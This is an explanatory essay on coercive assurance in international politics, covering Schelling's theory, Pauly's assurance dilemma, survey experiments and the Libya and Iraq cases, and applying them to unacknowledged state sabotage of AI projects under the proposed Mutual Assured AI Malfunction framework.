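# Coercive Assurance and Unacknowledged Sabotage of AI Projects

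## What does a threat of secret sabotage have to promise?

Coercion, in international politics, is the use of threats or limited harm to make another party choose to do what one demands. States coerce one another with sanctions, blockades and air strikes, and less visibly with sabotage, which is deliberate damage to a rival's factories, laboratories or computers. The coercer warns the target what will happen if it refuses, and promises that the punishment will stop, or never come, if it complies. Political scientists call this promise coercive assurance. A target that doesn't believe the promise has little reason to comply, however much it fears the punishment.

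States that sabotage a project often deny it or decline to say whether they were responsible, so they cannot easily promise openly to stop. The difficulty is old, but it gained a new application in 2025, when three authors proposed that great powers restrain one another's most dangerous artificial intelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them. Most of the concepts for thinking about it come from the 1960s, when strategists were trying to understand nuclear weapons and the bombing of North Vietnam.

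### Coercion and brute force

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A state using brute force takes, blocks or destroys the thing it cares about, whatever the enemy wants. A state using coercion leaves the enemy a choice and tries to influence it. Schelling borrowed an example from unarmed combat. A policeman can disable a man with a blow, but to make him walk to jail he needs a hold that hurts when the man resists and stops hurting when he cooperates. Schelling wrote that for violence to coerce, it has to be "avoidable by accommodation".

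The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. The German offensive at Verdun in the First World War was brute force if it was meant to use up French infantry as a military asset, but coercion if it was meant to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would welcome surrender. The shelling would have been the same in either case, so a French observer could not have determined its purpose by counting shells.

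### "And if you stop I won't"

Coercion can take the form of deterrence, which aims to keep the target from starting something, or compellence, Schelling's word for making the target change or stop what it is doing. Both need a promise not to carry out the threat if the target complies. Schelling pointed out in the chapter *The Art of Commitment* that "One more step and I shoot" deters an intruder only because it carries an unspoken "And if you stop I won't". An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

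In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) states the promise as "If you comply, I will not carry out my threat." The coercer does not claim to mean the target no harm, since it is threatening harm, and it does not offer a reward. Coercive assurance, he writes, is "neither stick nor carrot; it is the conditionality of the stick". Pauly gives an example of a threat without this promise from the time of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Asked what Washington wanted Iran to learn from the war, a senior official in the Bush administration replied, "Take a number." The official implied that Iran was in danger without saying what it could do about it.

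In deterrence, the target can more or less see the promise being kept, because each day that an intruder stays back and nobody shoots gives him more evidence that staying back works. Assurance is harder in compellence, because often the only way for a coercer to show that it is serious is to start the punishment and continue until the target acts. The target then has to judge whether the coercer will stop while it is still being hurt, with no quiet period as evidence. It also has to guess whether more demands will follow. Schelling's example is an order to move back a mile, which also implies a promise not to demand a second. He thought this promise was hard to demonstrate in advance without a long record of keeping one's word.

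One of his cases shows when the promise is easiest to make. In June 1945, French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the French withdrew. They knew who was applying the pressure and what would end it, and they could see that Truman was able to resume the supplies. The two countries were also allies, which must have helped.

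Some demands, such as halting a research programme, take longer to satisfy than a withdrawal from a valley because the target has to give up an activity and never resume it. For these demands, Schelling argued, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage, or the ability to start the punishment again. But that ability also lets the coercer break its promise not to punish a target that complies.

### Hidden operations and hidden sponsors

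Truman made his threat in his own name, but a saboteur usually hides something, and what it hides matters. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) adopts a distinction that American military and intelligence agencies draw between clandestine and covert action. In a clandestine operation, the attackers conceal the operation itself while they plan it and carry it out. In a covert operation, they conceal who sponsored it, even if everyone can see the results.

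Secrecy about an operation and secrecy about its sponsor often go together, but either can occur without the other. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, had to get into its victims' websites unnoticed, but then identified itself by putting its logo on them. Between 2014 and 2015, hackers stole personal data on millions of American federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management. The theft became public knowledge, but China denied any involvement.

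Poznansky and Perkoski argue that a state almost has to keep a cyber operation secret beforehand, because a victim who knows what is coming will fix the vulnerability. Claiming responsibility afterwards is a political choice. A state can do it publicly, or privately by leaving a signature or telling the victim.

Unacknowledged sabotage can coerce only if the target recognises that the damage is deliberate. If the operation stays hidden, the target blames bad luck or bad engineering and feels no pressure to change its policy. Schelling required that the victim understand which behaviour brings on the harm and which ends it, and a target that does not know it is under attack cannot understand this. If the target detects the sabotage but the sponsor stays silent, the target probably has a suspect and may have a good idea of what the suspect wants. It can then respond to pressure, but nobody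 will promise it that the sabotage will stop.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets out a theory of deterrence for AI based on threats of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they argue that a state that sees a rival racing to build it is in danger. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and it puts everyone's survival at risk if it loses control. They conclude that states will disable such a project before it nears completion, and that a government that foresees this will not attempt one.

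"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the standoff created by threats of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. It argues that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is relatively easy and large data centres are very hard to defend. Critics have disputed both the theory and the stability of such a standoff.

The proposal includes an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is spying by intelligence agencies on a rival's AI developers. The second is covert sabotage, which includes degrading a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) in ways the developer may not notice. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, and the fourth is physical strikes on the same targets. The highest is broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks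 and colleagues want the powers to make this ladder clear to one another, so that each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge and nobody misreads a cyberattack as the start of something worse. They also value attacks that leave few signs of intrusion, because these cause little diplomatic fallout, but this is in some tension with their wish to make the ladder clear.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as deterrence, which is accurate for a project that nobody has started. But the paper also says that several efforts to build superintelligence are already under way. Schelling observed that threatening an opponent to make it stop something it is already doing is much like compellence, because the coercer may have to act first and the target has to change course. A state that quietly degrades a running project in the hope that its rival will shelve it is practising compellence,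 so it needs the more demanding kind of promise. The paper says much more about making the threat understood than about making the promise believable. It does propose that states distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary commercial AI, partly through inspections, so that harmless data centres are less likely to be attacked.

### When giving way pays

A little arithmetic shows how much work the promise does. Take a government whose AI project is under sabotage and which is deciding whether to drop it. Let c be the cost of complying, which covers the abandoned research, the lost advantage and any humiliation. Let H be the harm that further sabotage would do. Let p_d be the chance of suffering that harm after defiance, and p_c the chance of suffering it after compliance. Defiance then costs p_d × H on average, and compliance costs c + p_c × H. The government does better by complying if

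c < (p_d − p_c) × H

The gap between p_d and p_c is what matters. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro make a similar point in words in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). They write that a rational target considers how likely the coercer is to carry out its threat if the target resists, and how likely it is to refrain from further demands if the target complies. The first likelihood is p_d. The second is roughly 1 − p_c, though they are thinking more of new demands than of a repeat of the old punishment.

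Suppose the target loses 5 by complying and 10 from sabotage, and the chance of sabotage after defiance is 0.8. The target then complies only if it puts p_c below 0.3, which means it must think the sabotage is more than 70% likely to stop. If the coercer doubles the harm to 20, the limit rises to 0.55. Pauly calls this choice a concession gamble, in which a more severe threat makes the target willing to accept a greater risk of a broken promise.

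The limit on p_c rises with the harm but never reaches 0.8. At a harm of 100, it is 0.75. If the target thinks p_c equals p_d, it expects the same sabotage whatever it does, so complying only adds c to its losses. Pauly likewise insists that some assurance is always necessary. Assurance may still not be enough, because with these numbers a target facing a harm of 6.25 or less does not gain by complying, even if it is certain that the sabotage would then end.

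The same calculation appears in the economics of law. In the standard theory, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain, convicting an innocent person damages deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, because each mistake narrows the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect. Similarly, a rise of 0.1 in p_c hurts a coercer exactly as much as a fall of 0.1 in p_d. An extra attack therefore gains the coercer nothing if it convinces the target equally that the coercer is resolved and that the coercer will never let up. Pauly calls the underlying trade-off the assurance dilemma.

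The formula leaves out harm the target has already suffered, because neither choice will undo it. This matters for compellence, where the coercer has usually done some damage by the time the target decides. That damage can be evidence of what the coercer is able to do, but only the prospect of further harm gives the target a reason to yield. Schelling warned that a compellent campaign can exhaust the opponent until he has nothing left to lose. By then H is close to zero and the coercer has little leverage.

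No government has such numbers, and a frightened or proud one may not weigh average losses at all. The formula also assumes that the harm is equally large after defiance and after compliance, although a coercer might well continue the sabotage at a lower level after the target complies. A fuller version would allow for that, but the target would still have to expect noticeably better treatment for complying.

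### Sabotage that needs no promise

A state that only wants to slow a project down can ignore these requirements, because it benefits from the damage itself. Schelling wrote that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration, and a delay doesn't require the target's collaboration. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, it set out to destroy the reactor, and presumably did not expect the raid to persuade Iraq to stop wanting nuclear weapons.

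Such a saboteur also has good reason to keep quiet. Poznansky and Perkoski expect attackers to be least likely to claim credit when they do not need the target to comply, as in operations to disrupt or damage physical infrastructure. An announcement could end the attacker's access to the target's systems and would gain it nothing. A good part of MAIM could work this way. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, and a state could achieve some of that delay simply by sabotaging projects for as long as it was able to.

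The promise becomes necessary once the saboteur wants the rival's government to make a decision, such as abandoning the project or accepting inspectors. The target will find it hard to tell this kind of coercion from an attempt only to delay the project, and one campaign can do both. In Schelling's account of the 1940 London raids, the bombs were pure violence to the people under them, while Churchill saw them as a cause of inefficiency because they made workers late or afraid to come in. A string of ruined training runs might likewise persuade a company's directors to give up, while their government sees only an expense. A government that suspects the saboteur only wants delay will expect the sabotage to continue for as long as it has anything worth delaying. p_c is then very close to p_d for any concession short of dismantling the whole project.

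## Why do targets of open coercion doubt that the pain will stop?

Governments doubt that compliance will end their troubles even when the coercer threatens them openly. Pauly collects estimates that American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, and that stronger states in general have got what they demanded in only 36 per cent of cases. Some political scientists have looked for the reason in the promise attached to the threat, which is that the pain will stop if the target complies. The traditional explanation is that targets thought the threats were bluffs, but this is hard to believe of American threats because the United States has used force so often.

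### An experiment with disputed islands

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested how much that promise matters by surveying a nationally representative online sample of 1,028 Americans. They had registered their hypotheses beforehand. Each respondent read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025 and acted as a foreign policy adviser to the president. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over a group of small, uninhabited islands that Japan administers (the Diaoyu in Chinese, the Senkaku in Japanese). If Washington refuses, China will harass and possibly fight American patrols to push them out of nearby waters. The Chinese president adds that he looks forward to peaceful relations after the dispute.

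The researchers varied two details at random. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others read that China did. Some read that China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam dividing another island chain, and others read that it had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate. The researchers use "reputation for restraint" to mean a record of leaving targets alone after they comply.

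*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2020) gives the exact questions. Respondents chose among four policies, from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died. They then rated, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to still challenge the American military presence later if the United States gave way. A lower second rating meant more belief in the assurance. The two ratings correspond roughly to p_d and p_c, the chances of suffering harm after defiance and after compliance.

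| What respondents read | Belief in the threat (five points) | Belief in the assurance (five points) | Willingness to resist (four points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

After adjusting for respondents' party, age, education and other traits, Cebul and colleagues estimated that power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. They also estimated that restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

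Power also made them less willing to resist, because it raised belief in the threat about twice as much as it lowered belief in the assurance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a coercer's power makes coercion fail. Cebul and colleagues suggest that it might when the threat is already so believable that more power would add little, but they did not test such a case.

The effects are modest. In the simplest comparison, average belief in the assurance was 1.72 when China had broken its deal with Vietnam and 2.06 when it had kept the deal, on a scale where 2 means "as likely as not". Even when China had kept the deal, the average respondent thought it was roughly as likely as not to return. But that record was a single episode described in a sentence or two, and a longer record might have a larger effect.

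Another limit is that the respondents were members of the public, who do not run foreign policy. Cebul and colleagues reply that officials tend to look further ahead, so assurances should matter more to them. They repeated the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a degree. In this group, the effect of restraint on belief in the assurance was about a quarter larger, and its effect on willingness to resist was about half larger. This mildly supports their reply, although presumably few of these respondents were foreign policy officials.

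The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that restraint lowered resistance partly by making people more likely to believe the assurance. But they could randomly assign only China's record, not belief in the assurance, which limits what the analysis can show about how belief affected choice. They also asked the policy question first, so some people may have fitted their beliefs to a choice they had already made. And all the respondents knew who was threatening them and what that state had done before, which a target of unacknowledged sabotage may not.

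### Why weak states resist strong ones

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) tries to explain why compellent threats often fail even though states usually make them against much weaker opponents. Sechser argues that giving way damages a target's reputation, because the challenger learns that it can push the target around. A weak state may therefore refuse a demand that it would have accepted had it been sure no more would follow. Pauly cites Finland, which fought the Soviet Union in 1939 with little hope of winning.

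In Sechser's model, a challenger that understands this loss can offset it by demanding less or paying the target. But military strength adds to the information problems between the two sides, so strong challengers have particular trouble judging what to offer.

In a later study, which Cebul and colleagues summarise, Sechser found that targets are more likely to resist challengers that are close by, that have attacked them before, or that can project power over long distances. These are the challengers best placed to make further demands. The pattern fits his argument, but he acknowledges that records of past crises do not show what the targets were thinking.

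Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler reason for resisting than the wish to look tough. On their account, the target expects further demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a payment can compensate a target for a damaged reputation but does little for one that expects the coercer to return.

Much of the statistical evidence on compellence comes from cases with explicit demands. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) compiles 210 episodes in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force. Sechser left out threats without a stated demand, since such a threat might fail only because the target misunderstood it. The dataset would therefore exclude a campaign of silent sabotage.

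### Promises that are costly to break

In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus use a formal model to work out when a state needs to give an assurance. Threats are useful in most disputes because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat secures a better settlement within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them, which can happen when the two sides place little value on a compromise or when power is shifting between them.

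The model also gives targets a reason to believe an assurance. As Cebul and colleagues explain, it assumes that a leader who breaks a public promise loses support at home, which is called an audience cost. Suppose that seizing a second province would be worth 3 to a leader, and the audience cost of breaking his promise to leave it alone would be 4. He will keep the promise, and a neighbour who knows both numbers can safely give up the first province. If the second province is worth 5 to him, he will seize it despite his promise.

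Kydd and McManus apply the model to the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, including the role of false assurances. Czechoslovakia gave up its borderlands and the fortifications there, and Germany occupied Prague the following March.

Scholars disagree about whether audience costs are large enough to restrain anyone. Cebul and colleagues cite doubts about them, but also a study that found leaders lose support when they enter a conflict after promising to stay out. Pauly adds that part of the audience at home may want the punishment to continue. Audience costs also only work if the audience has heard the promise.

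### The assurance dilemma and its remedies

In the islands experiment, power strengthened the threat but weakened the promise, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma on a small scale. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) introduced the theory, and Pauly's 2025 book develops it through four histories of pressure on nuclear programmes. The trade-off can be gradual, as when a coercer builds up its forces, or sudden, as when it recruits allies or passes a law to make its threat more severe and then can no longer end the punishment alone.

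The target may fear that the coercer is lying. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Sechser notes that Austria's leaders hoped Serbia would refuse the ultimatum they sent in July 1914. A coercer may also want to punish a target that has already given in. When Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes as a lesson to others, even after the crew was free.

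Pauly offers no separate remedy for bad faith. He advises leaders to decide before they threaten whether they would accept a concession. He also argues that using his other remedies is evidence of sincerity, because a coercer set on punishment would be unlikely to spend political capital on them. However, a coercer willing to carry out a long deception might still do so.

Even an honest coercer creates doubt when it attaches several demands to one punishment, which Pauly calls entangling the demands. South Africa's apartheid government faced pressure over both its nuclear programme and its racial policy. Its leaders concluded that conceding on the nuclear programme would bring no relief, because sanctions would continue over apartheid. Pauly recommends giving each demand its own punishment, so that meeting one demand ends some of the pain.

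In 1998, Britain and the United States tied the United Nations sanctions on Libya to the handover of two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, and left the American sanctions tied to Libya's weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions.

A coercer can also lose control of the punishment. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry in North America and let the troops withdraw. His Native allies, who had been counting on plunder, attacked them as they retreated. In 1940 a German commander won the surrender of Rotterdam by threatening to bomb it, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base late, and the bombers came anyway.

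A spoiler is an actor that can keep punishing the target after the main coercer has struck a bargain. In modern coercion, it may be an ally or a legislature. Pauly's remedy is to exclude spoilers until the bargain is done. When the United States and Britain negotiated secretly with Libya in 2003, they told neither Israel nor John Bolton, a State Department official who opposed such deals.

The last of Pauly's mechanisms is that a concession can reveal new guilt. A government that hands over a secret laboratory confirms that it had one, and the coercer may become angrier or raise its demands. Even a coercer that sincerely intends to stop may change its mind, because it does not know how it will react to what it finds. The coercer can address this doubt by showing the target how much it already knows.

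In October 2003 American and British intelligence intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. Four days later they took the evidence privately to Libya's intelligence chief, and within two weeks Libya had admitted inspectors. In November the Americans and British played the Libyans a recording of a conversation about buying centrifuges, and on the next visit the Libyans were much more forthcoming. In December Libya announced that it was giving up the programme.

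This remedy has the best evidence of the set, because each disclosure preceded a fuller admission and Muammar Qaddafi's son said that the discreet handling of the ship had reassured his father. Pauly admits to having less direct evidence of how Tripoli saw the handling of spoilers.

Libya also conceded in the year the United States invaded Iraq, so fear might explain its decision instead. Pauly argues that when the threat grew, Qaddafi asked for more assurance before conceding anything. The capture of Saddam Hussein, days before the announcement, made him hesitate, and it took a telephone call from Tony Blair, the British prime minister, to persuade him to go ahead.

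### Iraq: sanctions with or without inspectors

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council said it would ease economic sanctions only if Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The sanctions were severe for a country that had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. Saddam Hussein recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes in 2003, so historians can hear him discussing in private whether Iraq's coercers would keep their word.

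Saddam secretly destroyed his stocks of weapons in 1991 and admitted only what he thought the inspectors already knew. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the programmes, told the official preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to leave out everything else. They feared that a full confession would give the United States a pretext to attack. Because the weapons had been destroyed in secret, Iraq could not later prove that they were gone. By August 1991 Saddam was complaining to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread".

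The other mechanisms in Pauly's theory appeared over the next few years. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993 in the hope of immediate sanctions relief, but got none. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament and could block relief for anything less. When the inspectors reopened questions about missiles in early 1995, Saddam objected that they would close a file and "then start looking for its key". A former State Department official recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked any serious loosening of the sanctions, so even a willing US president would have had trouble delivering relief.

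In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and told the inspectors and American intelligence what he knew. Iraq's leaders could not tell how much he had revealed, so they assumed the worst and released many documents, which they pretended to have found on his chicken farm. Pauly treats this as strong evidence for his theory, because Iraq confessed as soon as it seemed that the coercers would learn nothing new from a confession.

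But the remedy can go badly wrong, as it did with Iraq. Some of the material surprised the inspectors, including evidence of a larger biological weapons effort than they had suspected, and Western governments concluded that Iraq was a skilful deceiver. According to a 2004 retrospective assessment by the Central Intelligence Agency, major concealment had in fact ended in 1995.

Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In terms of the earlier formula, he had concluded that p_c was as high as p_d, at least for sanctions, so he would gain nothing by admitting inspectors and would have to put up with them in his palaces. American officials gave him reason to think so. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its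 obligations on weapons.

Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors in August 1998. The inspectors left in December, and American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. Defiance brought extra punishment, but Saddam had expected bombing and evidently preferred it to more inspections.

Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* offers another reading of some of this. It covers thirty crises between the United States and weaker states since the Second World War, and attributes failed coercion to demands that threaten the target's survival. Haun suggests that the United States sometimes makes such demands knowingly, because a refusal makes going to war easier politically and diplomatically. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official American policy. After that, a more believable promise would have helped little, because meeting the demand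 would have ended his rule. Pauly accepts this for the later period and makes the strongest claims for his own theory about the years from 1993 to 1998.

He also reports a case that contradicts his theory. In November 2002, with an invasion force gathering and almost no reason to trust Washington, Saddam let the inspectors back in. He may have done so because he had no programme left to give up, and so had little to lose by complying. When c is near zero, complying is worthwhile even if there is only a small hope that it will improve the odds.

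### If punishing is costly, why would it continue?

Many theorists of coercion have assumed that targets will believe a coercer's promise to stop the punishment if they comply. Punishing a target also hurts the coercer, which loses money and lives in air strikes and trade under sanctions. Once the target has given the coercer what it wanted, further punishment looks wasteful, so a rational coercer will stop and a rational target will expect it to. On this view, the only doubt is whether the coercer will carry out its threat.

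Pauly replies that the argument assumes a single decision-maker with fixed preferences who gains nothing from the punishment itself. Often none of these assumptions holds. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser during the Gulf War, said in 2003 that the sanctions on Iraq had worked in the sense that Saddam could never rebuild his conventional army. For anyone who thought like that, lifting the sanctions after Iraq disarmed would have meant giving up a useful limit on its military.

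Contrary to the objection, stopping can also take effort. A state that is holding back an air strike keeps its promise by doing nothing, but a state that has imposed sanctions has to act to lift them, and its officials and legislators may not want to. Between 2009 and 2019, the American sanctions office added twice as many names to its lists as it removed.

The argument from cost is strongest where punishment takes a lot of resources and gains the coercer nothing except compliance. It also works where the concession removes the means or the motive to punish. In 2016 Turkey's president threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union helped pay for their upkeep. Money that housed the refugees in Turkey made the threat less dangerous, whatever he intended. A saboteur whose operations take few resources and who benefits from every month of delay is in nearly the opposite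 position.

Examples of coercers who go on punishing after a bargain may be rare, but Pauly argues that they should be rare even if the fear is well founded, because a target that doesn't trust the coercer will refuse the bargain in the first place. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test against the historical record, since coercers never had to keep the promises that targets distrusted most. Private deliberations such as Saddam's are therefore more informative than a count of broken promises.

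### Assurance and the commitment problem

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself for the future. In the usual version, the concession itself changes what the parties can do to each other. For example, after Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers. Washington then used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

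Whether coercive assurance differs from a commitment problem is partly a matter of labels, and the two main accounts disagree about which is the broader category. Pauly calls assurance an understudied type of commitment problem. Cebul and colleagues treat commitment problems as an especially stark form of a more general difficulty with assurances, which exists even when the issue at stake barely affects the balance of power.

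A target may fear that the coercer will not stop at all, or that it will stop but start again years later. Pauly argues that the immediate fear matters more, because a target that expects no relief has no reason to concede, however safe the distant future looks. His remedies also address the immediate fear. For example, separating two sets of sanctions can persuade a government that one set will end this year, but the government still will not know who will be in power in Washington in ten years.

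Demands to give up a weapons programme raise both fears at once, because the target gives up something that might have protected it later. The immediate promise to Libya held after the 2003 agreement. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations, and in 2006 Britain signed a letter renouncing the use of force against Libya. But in 2011, when Qaddafi threatened to crush an uprising, both countries joined the air campaign that helped topple him.

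According to people who were present, none of President Obama's senior advisers mentioned the 2003 bargain when they debated the intervention in Libya. They were thinking about a possible massacre. Other governments did connect the two, and in 2018 North Korean state media said the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and "then swallowed it up by force".

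## What does denial do to a promise to stop?

When Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, its leaders knew whose promises they were relying on. A government whose equipment keeps failing while the main suspect denies involvement is in a worse position. It may fear the suspect as much as Libya feared the United States, but nobody has told it that the failures will end.

### Who is speaking, and on what terms

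Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, observe that traditional theories of coercion require the target to see what brings on the harm and what would end it, and that covert action, almost by definition, does not show this. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, examine how far the traditional logic applies to cyberattacks and largely conclude that coercion by this means is less likely to work. They argue that "coercion in cyberspace requires attribution to be effective", where attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Part of the reason is that coercion depends on reassurance, and a target that doesn't know who is attacking it doesn't know whose promise it needs.

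An anonymous attacker can still make a promise. A ransomware gang locks its victim's files and demands money to unlock them. Vićić and colleagues, citing Jun (2021), give ransomware as an example of an attack that itself makes the threat and its condition clear. The gang hides its members' names but admits to locking the files, so it can offer to unlock them. A government that denies sabotage cannot make a similar offer, because it would be offering to end something it says it is not doing.

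Even coercers that act openly seldom spell out the promise to stop. Pauly counted the threats and coercive assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. Denial still matters because an open coercer can answer questions about a promise it has left unspoken. The French in the Aosta Valley could have asked Washington whether a partial withdrawal would bring back some of their supplies. But if a target of unacknowledged sabotage asks how much of its project it must close, the suspect will reply that it knows nothing about the matter.

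*Coercion and Cyberspace* (2018), an analysis for the Elcano Royal Institute, warns that other actors may treat a concession as an opportunity. Denial makes this worse because, when something breaks after the concession, the target may not be able to tell whether the first saboteur has broken its promise or a new one is responsible.

### Restraint that earns no credit

In the islands experiment, respondents trusted China's promise more after reading that China had kept an agreement with Vietnam. This was possible because both the dispute and the agreement were public. A state that never admits to starting a sabotage campaign cannot point to having stopped one. Other governments notice explosions and ruined equipment and infer who was responsible, so suspicion alone can give the state a reputation for sabotage. But they are unlikely to notice that nothing has broken for two years, so the state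 may never gain a reputation for restraint.

The former target knows more than anyone else, because it saw the failures begin and end. Even so, it may credit its own engineers or better security for ending them. If it does believe the saboteur chose to stop, it has little reason to tell the next target, and doing so would reveal that it gave in.

Denial also removes much of the audience cost of breaking a promise, because voters at home have heard only that their government was not involved. Foreign governments may be no better informed. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) asked why the targets of unclaimed attacks often feel sure who attacked them while everyone else remains in doubt. One known explanation is that the target has secret intelligence that it cannot share without exposing its sources. Pischedda and colleagues add that the target is angry, and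 angry people feel more certain, want someone to blame and pay less attention to contrary evidence.

To test this, they told some respondents that terrorists had attacked their own country and others that the target was a different country. In both versions, intelligence agencies and the media thought a fictional armed group was probably responsible, though it had not claimed the attack. Respondents whose own country was the victim were substantially more likely to name a culprit with confidence, and the statistical analysis suggested anger was part of the reason. The attackers were terrorists rather than a state, so the result applies to sabotage only by analogy.

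Real disputes have followed the same pattern. In 2007, Estonia's leaders blamed Russia for a wave of cyberattacks. Officials from other NATO countries held back from blaming Russia, even though the allies share a great deal of intelligence. After attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, the United States accused Iran and worked hard to persuade Japan and Germany, but both said the evidence was insufficient.

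Denial makes an outside power's guarantee of the bargain less reliable. The guarantor has to decide whether a new failure breaks the promise, and it will probably be less certain than the target. It may also have its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with the coercer. The target can still punish a breach itself, but it may hesitate too. The American government suspected al-Qaeda of bombing the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000, yet Presidents Clinton and Bush both held off retaliating because the evidence did not "nail down responsibility with certainty".

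Anger can also harm a coercer that has kept its word. Pischedda and colleagues suggest that an angry target may be too quick to rule out an accident, and slow to accept that an adversary is less aggressive than it had thought. Suppose the saboteur stops and a machine then breaks by accident. The target accuses the saboteur, whose truthful denial sounds exactly like its earlier false ones.

### Control over something that officially does not exist

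Pauly advises coercers to deal with spoilers by showing that they alone will decide whether to impose or lift the punishment. Truman could do this because he controlled the supplies. A state that denies sabotage often says or implies that somebody else did it, which implies that the state does not control the punishment.

In *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, Blagden (2020) points out that it is hard to establish whether the Russian state or pro-Russian "non-state" actors carried out the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, Finland in 2013 and Ukraine in 2014. If independent hackers were responsible, a promise from Moscow to stop would be worth little, because they might ignore it. If Moscow directed them, its promise would be worth more, but it could not make the promise convincingly while denying that it controlled them.

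A coercer could demonstrate control by pausing the sabotage on an agreed date. But the target might think the pause was luck unless the coercer said it was deliberate, and saying so comes close to an admission.

### If they lie about the attack, will they lie about ending it?

Pischedda and Cheon, in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (2023), suggest that targets may also see a refusal to acknowledge an attack as a sign of deceitfulness, and infer that the attacker would break a promise to end hostile acts in return for concessions.

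A coercer's denial of sabotage is evidence that it will break its promise to stop only to the extent that promise-breakers are more likely than promise-keepers to deny sabotage. Suppose a target initially thinks the coercer is equally likely to keep or break its promise. If nine in ten promise-keepers and nine in ten promise-breakers would deny the sabotage, the denial doesn't change the odds. If only six in ten promise-keepers would deny it, the chance that this coercer will keep its promise falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Almost every state denies some of its covert operations, so the first pair of numbers may be closer to the truth. A target government that runs covert operations of its own presumably understands this.

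The target may also think that the lie was meant for other people. Bloch and McManus (2024) argue in *Denying the Obvious* that people shrewd enough to see through an implausible denial are likely to understand that it serves some purpose other than fooling them. The denial may even show some consideration for the target. But a target that sees the coercer mislead allies and voters for convenience has still learned something about how far it can trust the coercer's promises.

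Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *Does plausible deniability work?*, tested the wider effects of denial with an experiment. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they surveyed 854 US residents, using quotas to match the census for gender, age and education. Everyone read about a fictional explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was being used to send weapons to Ukraine. They also read that President Putin had earlier warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the supplies continued, and that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia the likely culprit but could not exclude an accident. The experiment randomly varied only whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility.

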